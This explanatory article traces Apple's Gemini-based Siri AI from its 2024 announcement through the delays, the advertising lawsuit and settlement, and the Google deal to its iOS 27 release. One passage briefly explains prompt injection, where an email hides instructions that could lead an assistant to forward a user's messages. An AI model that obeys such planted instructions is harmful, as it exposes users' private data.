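# Apple's Gemini-based Siri chatbot in iOS 27, from the May 2026 reports to its release

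## The Siri that Apple promised in 2024 and postponed

In May 2026, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple would turn Siri into a chatbot and agent with its own app, running partly on Google's Gemini models, and would label it a beta. Apple announced the product as Siri AI on June 8 and released it with iOS 27 on September 14, still as a beta.

Siri AI can draw on a user's information and work across the apps on a device. Fortune (2026) described these abilities as improvements that Apple had first promised in 2024. Before customers could use them, Apple had advertised them, postponed them, discarded one working version and agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit.

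### Fixed commands and language models

Siri came to the iPhone in 2011, labeled a beta at first, and for more than a decade it worked mostly by sorting requests into categories that engineers had defined in advance. Speech recognition turned the recording into text. A classifier then picked the subject area (weather, timers, messages, music) and the most likely command within it, and a further step extracted the details the command needed. From "text Anna that I'm running late", the software would get the command to send a message, with Anna as the recipient and "I'm running late" as the body. Ordinary program code then carried out the command, and the spoken reply was usually a template with the details filled in. From 2016, outside developers could connect their apps, but only for request types that Apple had defined, such as booking a ride or making a payment.

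This design worked well for setting a timer because it was fast, took little computing power and did the same thing every time. It worked poorly for requests its engineers had not foreseen. A request that fitted no category ended in a web search or an apology, and one that needed two categories at once usually failed. The software also retained little from one exchange to the next, so it often could not interpret a follow-up such as "and how far is that?"

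Engineers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model composes an answer piece by piece from everything in the conversation so far, and it has no list of permitted requests. A chatbot is a program that uses such a model to hold a written or spoken conversation; OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known.

Developers use a technique called tool calling to let a model do more than generate text. They give the model descriptions of functions, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that looks up a flight. Instead of an answer, the model can then output a request to run one of these functions with particular inputs. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a second call. An AI system that carries out tasks by taking steps like these in apps or tools, as well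 as answering, is called an agent. The drawback of this flexibility, which matters for what happened in 2025, is that errors can be harder to notice. Users generally noticed when the old classifier failed, but a language model can retrieve the wrong email and report its contents in a fluent, plausible sentence.

### What Apple showed in June 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its operating systems, on June 10, 2024 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference. The features included a Siri with three new abilities.

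Apple called the first of these personal context, meaning that Siri would use a person's own messages, emails, photos and other data to answer a request. In the demonstration, a presenter asked when her mother's flight would land, then what their lunch plan was, and then how long it would take to get there from the airport. No single command in the older Siri's list could answer any of these questions. For the first, Siri would have to work out who the user's mother is, find the email with her flight details and check them against live flight data. The lunch plan was in a text conversation that probably didn't contain the words "lunch plan". For the last question, Siri would have to remember the two earlier answers, since "there" is the restaurant, and get a route from a maps service.

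Onscreen awareness meant that Siri could use whatever the phone was displaying. If a friend sent a new address in a message, the user could ask Siri to add "this address" to the friend's contact card, without copying it or naming the friend. The third ability was taking actions within and across apps. Apple showed a user asking Siri to improve a photo and then to put it in a note. App developers would describe their apps' functions in a standard form so that Siri could use them. Because all three abilities involve private data, Apple said the processing would run on the device or on Private Cloud Compute, its server system designed to prevent anyone, including Apple, from accessing the data.

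According to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*, Apple did not put an exact release date in writing but indicated that the features would arrive in the coming months. Apple then showed the new Siri in use in advertisements for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024 without it.

### The postponement and the reasons for it

On March 7, 2025, Apple conceded that it would miss its schedule. Its spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy gave a statement to John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, and TidBITS reprinted it in *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*. Roy first listed what Siri had gained in the previous six months, including typed requests and a connection to ChatGPT. She then wrote, without explaining why, that the features that drew on personal context and acted within and across apps would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple anticipated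 releasing them "in the coming year".

A possible explanation leaked a week later. Simon Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quoted Gurman's report of an internal meeting at which an Apple executive named Walker told the Siri team that the company had postponed the features over quality. Walker said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. These figures are second-hand, and it is not known how Apple counted a success, but they would explain the decision. If each of the three questions in the airport demonstration succeeded 80% of the time, and the failures were independent, a user would get all three right about half the time. At two-thirds, it would be about three times in ten.

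When the delay was announced, Willison, a software developer with no part in the project, suspected a different cause. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison suggested that the problem was security, and in particular prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions to a language model inside text that the model will process. An assistant is especially exposed if it has access to private data, can take actions, and regularly receives emails from strangers. A message could contain an instruction to forward the user's other messages, and the model might follow it. The concern is sound, but it remains a guess as an explanation of the delay, and neither Walker's reported remarks nor Apple's statement directly supports it.

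Apple was still publicly attributing the delay to quality on May 1, 2025, when its chief executive, Tim Cook, said on an earnings call that the company needed more time for the features to meet its "high quality bar", as MacRumors reported in *Tim Cook*. MacRumors added that Apple had moved responsibility for Siri from its head of AI, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. The next WWDC, in June 2025, did little to resolve the uncertainty. Fortune (2025) quoted the Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee as saying of a properly capable Siri, "We just don't know when that will happen."

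Rockwell gave a fuller account a year later, in a talk to journalists after the June 2026 announcement. He said Apple did have a working version of the new Siri in 2025, which was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". According to the quotations in TechRadar, the team felt this version was not delivering the experience they wanted, so they "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt it. Sha reports in *Apple Just Explained Why Siri AI in iOS 27 Took so Long* that the scrapped version added tool calling to the old assistant, whereas the rebuilt Siri runs on new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Apple went on to develop with Google.

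The flaw in the first design, then, was that it extended the command-matching Siri. Apple has explained little beyond that. One likely difficulty is that such a hybrid contains two systems that handle requests differently, and it has to choose between them for each request. The airport questions need both systems. Opening a route in a maps app is a typical fixed command, but the destination comes from a text conversation that only a language model can interpret, and Siri could lose context at each handover. This would fit a failure rate of 20 to 33%, though Rockwell did not make that connection in the remarks these outlets published.

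Rockwell's account also differs in emphasis from the earlier ones. In March 2025, the stated problem was that the features did not work reliably enough. In June 2026, while presenting the replacement, Rockwell gave the more flattering explanation that a working version had fallen short of the team's ambitions. Both can be true, since a team that cannot get an architecture from 80% to dependable may well conclude that the architecture was too modest. But the version he described as "working" was probably not ready for customers.

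### The lawsuit over the advertising

Apple pulled its advertisements after the postponement. They had been running for months by then, The Washington Times (2026) noted. Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in the Northern District of California on March 19, 2025, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026) from Clarkson Law Firm, which represents him. Seven related suits followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, and the court consolidated the litigation under Landsheft's name.

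The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. They argued that Apple, facing declining iPhone sales, had used AI capabilities that "did not exist at the time" to sell the iPhone 16, and that buyers had overpaid as a result. AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* quotes their claim that the features would not exist "for two or more years, if ever". They were nearly right about the timing, since Siri AI came out just under two years after the iPhone 16. The plaintiffs singled out commercials with the actor Bella Ramsey, which they said led consumers to believe that the enhanced Siri was already available. According to the complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*, the phones offered a "significantly limited or entirely absent version" of Apple Intelligence.

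Apple agreed in December 2025 to settle without admitting wrongdoing, and the terms became public in May 2026. In a statement reproduced by AARP, Apple pointed to the dozens of AI features it had shipped and said the settlement concerned "the availability of two additional features". Apple did not name them in the statement, but it had also mentioned two features in its March 2025 notice: personal context and action within and across apps.

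The plaintiffs' lawyers had their own reasons to settle. Law360 reports that they listed the timing of the features' eventual release among the risks of continuing the case. That concern is fair, because if Apple had delivered the promised Siri as a free update before a trial, it could have argued that buyers had lost only time.

The settlement covers US residents who bought an eligible phone in the United States, not for resale, between June 10, 2024 (the day of the WWDC announcement) and March 29, 2025 (three weeks after the postponement). The eligible models are the iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max. Buyers can claim for more than one phone. The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it rises, up to a cap of $95, if few people claim and falls if very many do.

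The payment per device depends almost entirely on how many owners claim. About 37 million devices qualify, so if every owner claimed, the $250 million would come to less than $7 each even before legal fees. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would drop to $25 at about 7 million claims and reach the $95 maximum at about 1.8 million. Both figures imply that roughly $170 million to $175 million will be left for buyers after legal and administrative costs. In a court filing of November 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that, judging by early participation, claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 a device, the amount by which their experts think buyers overpaid. If the same total is left for buyers, a payment of $61.06 would correspond to a little under 3 million claims, or about 8% of the eligible devices.

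In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, the developer and blogger Michael Tsai (2026) thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had bought a phone for $800 or more because of features that never came, though he was not sure what would have been better. A longer return period is the usual remedy for a disappointing product, but it is of little use to people who no longer have their old phone.

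The court gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. Five of the named plaintiffs had opposed it because it treated all buyers alike. They thought some claims were worth much more than others and wanted the class divided. The judge disagreed, reasoning in the *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the missing Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone. The order contains no finding on whether Apple misled anyone.

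It also set the final approval hearing for September 29, 2027, a date that still appears in some reports. In August 2026 the judge moved the hearing to February 24, 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). Claims opened in September and close on December 21, 2026, which is also the last day to object or opt out. Payments require the judge's final approval and would follow 60 days after the settlement takes effect. An appeal would delay them.

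Despite the settlement, Apple still faces a shareholder class action over the delay, with South Korea's National Pension Service as lead plaintiff. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the shareholders blame the late AI features for a fall in Apple's share price, which they say cost them billions of dollars.

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission is also reviewing the same iPhone 16 advertising. In November 2026 its investigators recommended a fine, which could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million), or 2% of related sales. Lee (2026), in *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads*, reports that the case concerns nine features on Apple's iPhone 16 website. Four did not arrive as advertised, according to KMUG's *공정위, 아이폰 16 ‘애플 인텔리전스’ 광고 심의 착수* (2026). The worst case was personal context, which Apple had promised in Korean for early April 2025 and delivered in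 October 2026. Apple disputes the investigators' conclusions and has until early January 2027 to respond in writing. The commission has not yet ruled.

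## How Apple came to build on Google's Gemini

Apple postponed the personalized Siri in March 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it would build the next version with Google. In between, it changed the leadership of both Siri and its wider AI work, tested its own language models against those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and, because of the price, reportedly passed over the model it rated highest. Most of this account comes from Gurman's reporting for Bloomberg, which relies on unnamed sources. The January announcement was a joint statement of two short paragraphs.

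### New leaders for Siri and AI

News that Mike Rockwell was taking over Siri from John Giannandrea broke on March 20, 2025, less than two weeks after the postponement. Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman* (2025). Rockwell would report to Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief. About a month later, according to Fortune, Giannandrea, a former Google executive, was also set to lose Apple's robotics project, though he continued to run most of the company's AI work.

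Rockwell therefore had to deliver a working Siri without running the team that made Apple's models. That probably made it easier for him to ask whether another company's models were better, which he did soon after taking over.

On December 1, 2025, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in the spring. Amar Subramanya, a longtime AI researcher who had worked at Google and Microsoft (Smith, 2025), became vice president of AI under Federighi. His responsibilities include machine-learning research, AI safety and the Apple Foundation Models, which run Apple Intelligence. The rest of Giannandrea's organization went to executives Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue.

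Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) harshly criticized his record, noting that Apple entered generative AI two years after ChatGPT made the technology famous. His departure put Siri and the models under one executive again, this time Federighi. Subramanya could have had little to do with choosing Google, since Bloomberg had described the deal as nearly final almost a month before his appointment. In April 2026, Apple announced that John Ternus would succeed Cook as chief executive and that Cook would become executive chairman.

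### The search for a model

Rockwell told his group to find out whether Siri would handle requests better with Apple's own models or with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, a family of large language models that shares its name with Google's chatbot. After several rounds of testing, Rockwell and other executives judged Anthropic's technology the most promising for Siri, according to a June 30, 2025 Bloomberg report quoted in Siegler's *Hey Siri, Time for that Lobotomy*. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, then opened talks with Anthropic.

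Developers who use a chatbot company's model usually send each request to that company's servers. For Siri, this would have meant sending the contents of users' emails and messages to another company, when Apple had promised in 2024 to process them on the device or on Private Cloud Compute. Apple therefore asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on its own cloud infrastructure for testing, as Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) reported. That infrastructure uses Apple's own chips, and Siegler thought getting outside models to run on them might be the biggest technical hurdle.

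Apple was still developing its own models at this point, and South China Morning Post's *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI* described an active in-house project called LLM Siri. By August, according to 9to5Mac (2025), Apple was building two versions of the new assistant in parallel, Linwood with its own models and Glenwood with outside technology. Running both was presumably expensive, but it let Apple compare finished assistants as well as models, and gave it an alternative if no supplier offered acceptable terms.

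The problem was Anthropic's asking price, which the June report described as a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Gurman said Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Claude, but Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for three years.

A CNET article reposted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* gives a lower figure, citing a Bloomberg report that Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless $1.5 billion was only an opening price. In that case, if the price doubled each year, the third year alone would have cost $6 billion.

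Technical trouble with Claude seems a less likely explanation for the breakdown. In the same interview, Gurman said Apple "runs on Anthropic" internally and has custom versions of Claude on its own servers for product development. Apple could evidently run the model on machines it controlled, though serving a company's employees is far easier than serving its customers.

Google joined the contest late. On August 22, 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model and that Google had started training one to run on Apple's servers. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, and in 2024 the two companies had come close to a more limited deal for Gemini to supply Siri with general knowledge, according to 9to5Mac.

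Gurman reported in early November that Apple had chosen Google. In the newsletter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic had offered the better model but that Google "made more sense financially", partly because of its search relationship with Apple. He didn't expect either company ever to discuss the partnership publicly, but they confirmed it ten weeks later.

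OpenAI's role is less clear. According to iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google's Brain Over OpenAI's Ambition*, a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the company had made "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's custom model provider. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that OpenAI wanted to pursue its own devices with Jony Ive, the iPhone's original lead designer. OpenAI had a clear interest in this account, which surfaced only after Apple had chosen Google. But OpenAI was planning to compete with the iPhone, so it did have a reason to keep its best technology out of it. ChatGPT remained available through Siri under a separate arrangement.

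Google may have had advantages besides price. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that owning its cloud might have let Google offer Apple better guarantees on privacy and intellectual property. This is an outsider's theory, but it fits Apple's insistence on controlling where the model ran.

### The joint statement of January 12, 2026

The announcement was oddly casual for a deal of this size. CNBC published the statement first, and John Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball (2026) that the statement seemed to have gone to nobody else. Google then posted a short version on X. Apple declined to discuss the terms.

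The full statement, published by Google (2026), announces a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple's next Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple would use these models in later Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized Siri "coming this year". Apple's stated reason was that, after careful evaluation, it had found that Google's technology provides "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models". The statement also says Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

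The statement does not explain what "based on" means. It could mean that Apple fine-tunes a Gemini model, training it further so that it responds the way Apple wants. It could also mean distillation, or using a large model to train a smaller one. In March 2026, The Information reported that the agreement lets Apple do both, citing a person with direct knowledge for the claim about distillation.

MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) explains how the distillation would work. Apple gives Gemini a series of tasks and collects its answers and an account of the reasoning behind them. It then uses this material to train a much smaller model to produce similar results. Such a model can be fast enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. According to The Information, Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centers for this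 purpose, considerably more than an ordinary customer gets.

So the statement did not mean that Apple would put Google's chatbot on the iPhone and call it Siri. Federighi stressed this when Apple presented the finished product in June 2026. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). This excludes the standard Gemini models, but not a custom Gemini model or Apple models distilled from one.

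Apple's stated reason is harder to reconcile with Gurman's account, in which Anthropic had the better model, but both could be accurate. The tests that Claude won took place before the end of June 2025, and Google trained its custom model later. "The most capable foundation" can also refer to more than test scores. A model that Apple is allowed to modify and distill, from a supplier with enough computing power, could be the better foundation even if another model gave better answers. Still, a company announcing a supplier has good reason to mention quality and leave out the price.

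The phrase "coming this year" referred to the personalized Siri that Apple had promised in 2024. The statement did not mention a chatbot or a Siri app, and its only deadline was the end of 2026.

### What the companies did not confirm

The best-known figures come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (November 5, 2025), which reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Apple's existing cloud model had 150 billion, according to Android Authority, so Google's would be eight times as large.

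The November report, as quoted by 9to5Mac, also said that Gemini would run Siri's planner, which decides how to carry out a complicated task, and its summarizer, which pulls information together. Apple's own models would keep some of the other functions. For a request like the one in the 2024 airport demonstration, a planner would decide to look for an email with the flight number and then check the flight's status, and a summarizer would turn the results into an answer.

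Apple and Google confirmed the partnership in January 2026 but did not confirm any of these details. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms and repeated Bloomberg's own figure of about $1 billion a year.

A person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times that it was structured as a cloud-computing contract and could lead to Apple paying Google several billion dollars over time, according to Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features*. Under a license, Apple would pay for the right to use a model, while a cloud contract normally covers computing capacity and services, often billed by usage. Usage-based billing may be why the source said only what the deal "could" cost.

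A cloud contract is slightly odd for a model that was supposed to run on Apple's own servers. It makes more sense if Google was also going to supply some of the computing. The joint statement mentioned Google's cloud technology, and Google's data centers eventually had a role in Siri AI.

iDrop News took the Financial Times report as more or less confirming the $1 billion a year. That is too generous. Several billion dollars over an unstated number of years is compatible with $1 billion a year, but also with half or twice as much. The often-repeated total of $5 billion is weaker still, since it is an estimate by Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management. None of these reports cites a company filing or a court document for the price, so $1 billion a year remains a well-sourced press figure from before the deal was final.

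The reported figure of 1.2 trillion parameters belongs to an earlier model than the one planned for the iOS 27 chatbot. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which draws mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, distinguishes the two by their internal names. Apple Foundation Models Version 10 had 1.2 trillion parameters and was meant for a Siri update in the spring of 2026. Version 11, which was more capable and might run on Google's servers, was meant for the chatbot. (Apple numbers its models differently in public.) Articles that apply the 1.2 trillion figure to the Siri AI released in September are therefore making an assumption.

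The January statement also differed from the November report in announcing a collaboration of several years and saying that Apple's own next models would be based on Google's. In November, Apple was expected to use Gemini only until its own systems were ready, according to the summary in Reuters' *Apple to use Google’s AI model to run new Siri* (2025). Briefs' *Apple and Google Finalize $1B Deal for AI-Powered Siri Rebuild* (2025) said that Apple was working on its own cloud model with 1 trillion parameters, which could be ready as early as 2026. Apple may still intend to become independent, but by January it had evidently stopped treating its own models and Google's as separate alternatives.

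### The case for and against renting a rival's model

Gruber (2025) argued for the deal on the grounds that Apple should use its own models if they can compete with the best on the market, and otherwise use Google's if those are better. Some readers objected that Apple, by Gurman's account, had turned down the best model to save money. This is a fair criticism of the idea that Apple was pursuing excellence at any price, but it weakens the case for the deal less, because Apple's alternative was its own technology, which had already failed to produce a Siri it was willing to release.

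The financial argument for the deal is that Apple can avoid spending as much as its competitors. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and model training, while Apple could act as a "kingmaker" by choosing among them, according to the Financial Times analysis summarized in iClarified's *Apple Avoids AI Infrastructure Arms Race With Multi-Billion Dollar Google Deal* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's article likewise calls the reported price inexpensive, and credits Apple with playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic off against each other. By comparison, Google pays Apple $20 billion a year for search, or $1 billion about every 18 days.

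Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the opposing case in *Apple Is Handing a Lot of Power to Its Huge Rival* (Olson, 2026), published the day after Apple presented Siri AI. She saw the start of a deepening relationship with one of Apple's biggest competitors, and the Business Times version of the column warned that Apple risks relying too much on Google and giving it leverage. The worry is reasonable because Google also makes Android, the main alternative to the iPhone's software. Google could ask for more money once Siri depends on Gemini, or give Android phones its best models first.

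Bank of America analysts told clients that the deal also reinforced Gemini's position as a leading model for mobile devices and should reassure investors about Google's search distribution, Fortune reported. Gemini already powered AI features on Android and on Samsung's phones, so Google would now supply AI technology for both Android phones and iPhones.

The search payments limit Google's leverage somewhat, since Google also needs access to iPhone users. Apple's best protection would be the ability to switch to another supplier or to its own models, which it needs skilled people to build. The search for an outside model made those people harder to keep even before Apple approached Google. Morale had fallen in the Foundation Models team, where some people felt blamed for Apple's slow progress and others had left, according to June 2025 reporting in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI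 efforts for Siri revamp*. The engineers behind MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning software, nearly quit together until Apple made counteroffers. Competing pay also contributed, as Meta and OpenAI were reportedly offering researchers packages of up to $40 million a year, far more than Apple usually paid.

In June 2025, when he still expected the supplier to be OpenAI, Siegler had suggested a middle course in which Apple could use an outside model at first and let its own models, even if distilled from someone else's, gradually take over. The agreement with Google seems to allow something like this. Apple's engineers still train models, and a distilled model on an iPhone works without Google's help. But a distilled model generally inherits the limits of the larger one, so Apple would need access to newer versions of Gemini, or a comparable model of its own, to keep up. It is also not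 publicly known whether Apple could keep using the distilled models if the agreement ended. At the end of November 2026, a year after Bloomberg called Gemini a stopgap, The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* still described Apple's assistant as based on Google's models.

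## The timetable in early 2026 and what Tim Cook told investors

When Apple and Google announced their partnership on January 12, 2026, Apple's public deadline for the personalized Siri was the end of the year, but its internal deadline was March, according to Bloomberg. Apple missed the March deadline, and by April it was expected to release a chatbot with iOS 27 in September instead of the more modest upgrade planned for the spring. Tim Cook's earlier comments had been too general to need correcting, so his public statements barely changed in these months.

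### From assistant to chatbot

Apple's executives had explained in 2025 why they did not want a chatbot. After WWDC that June, Craig Federighi told Tom's Guide that Apple wanted to "meet people where they are", with AI features inside the apps they already used, such as live translation in Messages. In the same interview, published as *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said that Apple Intelligence "isn't a destination for us". Federighi thought it reasonable that people used chatbots to gather their thoughts, or even as a stand-in therapist, but this was not the main thing Apple had set out to build.

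On January 21, 2026, Mark Gurman reported that Apple would turn Siri into its first chatbot. His Bloomberg report, which The Star also ran as *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (2026), gave the project's code name as Campos. Users would open it the way they already opened Siri and could speak or type. Like ChatGPT, it would search the web, generate images and analyze uploaded files. It would also be able to see what was on the screen, change device settings and work inside Apple's own apps. Apple was designing it so that the company could later replace the underlying models, which would reduce its dependence on Google.

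Gurman gave competition as the main reason for the change. Samsung, Google and several Chinese manufacturers had already built conversational AI into their phones, and ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI, which was planning its own devices, had also hired several dozen Apple engineers. Apple had already built an internal app, Veritas, in 2025 to let employees test the new Siri engine through a text chat.

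John Gruber called the news a welcome "180° turn on chatbots" in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026). He argued that users could never go back to a good answer from Siri, whereas he reread old ChatGPT conversations almost every day.

Apple had not fully settled this point in January, when Gurman wrote that Apple was testing the chatbot as a separate app but did not plan to offer that app to customers. Siri AI does have an app. In June 2026, Federighi said in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) that the company "did go back and forth" over how people should return to an earlier chat, and decided that a home screen app was the most natural way. He still insisted that Siri was not "a separate chatbot", because it works with whatever the user is doing at the time. That is a real difference from ChatGPT, but an app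 that stores past conversations is a destination in the ordinary sense, so Gruber's description seems closer to the truth than Apple's claim that its focus had not changed.

### The missed update in March

Apple releases a new numbered version of iOS each September and smaller updates over the following months. As of January, according to Gurman, the company planned to use iOS 26.4, expected in March or April, to add the features promised in 2024 to Siri's existing interface. The chatbot would follow in iOS 27.

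Apple never announced the first of these dates. In its March 2025 postponement notice, it had promised the features "in the coming year", which a customer could have taken to mean by March 2026. In June 2025 Apple confirmed to Tom's Guide that it meant calendar year 2026, which gave it nine more months. Federighi added that Apple would name a date only when the software was ready for people outside the company to try.

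The iOS 26.4 date came from Gurman's sources. At the end of January, he still predicted that Apple would unveil the new Siri in February, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* (2026).

On February 11 he reported that testing had gone badly and that Apple was spreading the features over later releases, some in iOS 26.5 in May and others perhaps not until iOS 27. Siri misunderstood some requests, took too long over others, and cut people off when they spoke quickly. It sometimes passed ChatGPT questions that Apple's own technology should have been able to answer. Late in 2025 the software had been so slow that some of its developers already expected a delay of months. The full report appears in The Star's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026).

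The feature most likely to slip was personal context, which would let Siri, for example, find and play a podcast that a friend had recommended in a text message. Commands with several steps, such as finding a photo, editing it and sending it to someone, were also behind. Apple had already postponed both abilities in March 2025, so iOS 26.4 would have delivered rather little of the original promise without them. Test versions of iOS 26.5 contained a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of the personal context feature. Gurman took this as a sign that Apple might release it with a warning that it was unfinished.

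Gurman suggested that Apple's strict approach to privacy might be one reason for the slow progress. This may be true, since Apple does not train its models on material taken directly from users and has to keep their requests hidden on its servers. But privacy rules would not explain why the assistant interrupted people who spoke quickly. Several of the reported faults look like ordinary problems of speed and reliability, and Apple had also cited reliability as its reason for abandoning the earlier version. In June 2025 Federighi said that Apple could "push and push" on the old architecture without reaching the quality it needed. The new architecture was supposed to solve this, but apparently had not done so by February.

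Apple told CNBC the next day that Siri was still on track for 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* pointed out that this did not contradict Gurman, who had written about internal dates. Apple's shares fell 5% that day, their worst since the previous April, according to the CNBC story quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple says new LLM Siri is still on track to launch* (2026). That is about $200 billion for a company worth roughly $4 trillion. CNBC also mentioned regulatory scrutiny of Apple's news app, so Siri probably does not account for the whole fall.

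Apple released the first test version of iOS 26.4 in mid-February and the finished update on March 24, both without the new Siri. The finished update added eight new emoji and an AI playlist maker, but users were still waiting for the new Siri (The Washington Times, 2026). By April 1, *iOS 27’s new Siri is coming* (Christoffel, 2026) described it as an iOS 27 feature that Apple would unveil at WWDC on June 8, so the two stages of the January plan had become one.

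Only Bloomberg's unnamed sources support the claim that Apple had aimed for March. Apple's plans for another product make the claim more believable, though Bloomberg is the source for those too. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026), Apple had planned to release a smart home display in March 2026, when it hoped the new Siri would be ready, but postponed it until later in the year. Apple had already delayed the display once, from spring 2025, for the same reason.

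The next official word on timing came on April 22, when Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said at the company's cloud conference in Las Vegas that the partnership's models would help power a more personalized Siri "coming later this year". The headline of MacRumors' *Google Confirms Gemini-Powered Siri Coming Later This Year* (2026) treated this as a confirmation, and heise online's *Google Cloud* (2026) treated it as a first hint about the schedule. It added little to the January joint statement, which was nearly the same except for the word "later", and by late April any release in 2026 would have been later in the year. Kurian was more informative about the business side, describing Google as Apple's "preferred cloud provider", which fits the Financial Times' description of the deal as a cloud-computing contract.

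### Five earnings calls

Cook spoke about the delayed Siri on five consecutive quarterly earnings calls, in which a company's executives present results and take analysts' questions. MacRumors quoted his remarks from May 2025. *Tim Cook Says Apple is 'Making Good Progress' on Personalized Siri Features* (2025) quoted those from July, and MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Says Revamped Siri on Track to Launch* (2025) quoted those from October. Jason Snell of the website Six Colors transcribed the two calls in 2026, in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026) for January and *This is Tim (and John and Kevan)* (Snell, 2026) for April.

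| Date of call | Cook on the release | Cook on the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | "we need more time" | "making progress" |
| July 31, 2025 | "we expect to release these features next year" | "making good progress" |
| October 30, 2025 | "we expect to release it next year" | "making good progress" |
| January 29, 2026 | "a more personalized Siri coming this year" | Apple and Google are "collaborating" on the models |
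| April 30, 2026 | "a more personalized Siri to users coming this year" | The collaboration with Google is "going well" |

Cook's first statement was the frankest. He blamed quality for the delay and offered no date. In July he gave a year, but Apple had already disclosed it in June. In October he repeated the July statement, and the most popular reader comment under MacRumors' story was "December 31, 2026," the last day that would fit what Cook had promised.

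What Cook promised also became vaguer. In May and July 2025, he spoke of "these features", meaning the ones Apple had announced in 2024, which anyone could check against the original presentation. From October he promised only "a more personalized Siri", which Apple could have delivered with personal context alone, without the ability to act across apps.

In January 2026 Cook replaced "we expect to release" with "coming", which sounds firmer but doesn't commit Apple to anything more. The phrase came almost word for word from the joint statement with Google. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked how Apple had chosen Google and whether Apple might share in any revenue, as it does with search. Cook repeated the joint statement's reason for the choice and said Apple was not releasing the details. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked how Apple's models would differ from outside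 ones. Cook told him to "think of it as a collaboration" and said Apple would continue some work of its own.

Gurman had reported on the chatbot eight days earlier, but Cook did not mention one. The product he described in January was probably still the smaller upgrade for iOS 26.4. In April he used almost the same words, although the release had slipped to iOS 27 and the product had become a chatbot with its own app. Cook's statements gave no sign that Apple had missed a target between the two calls.

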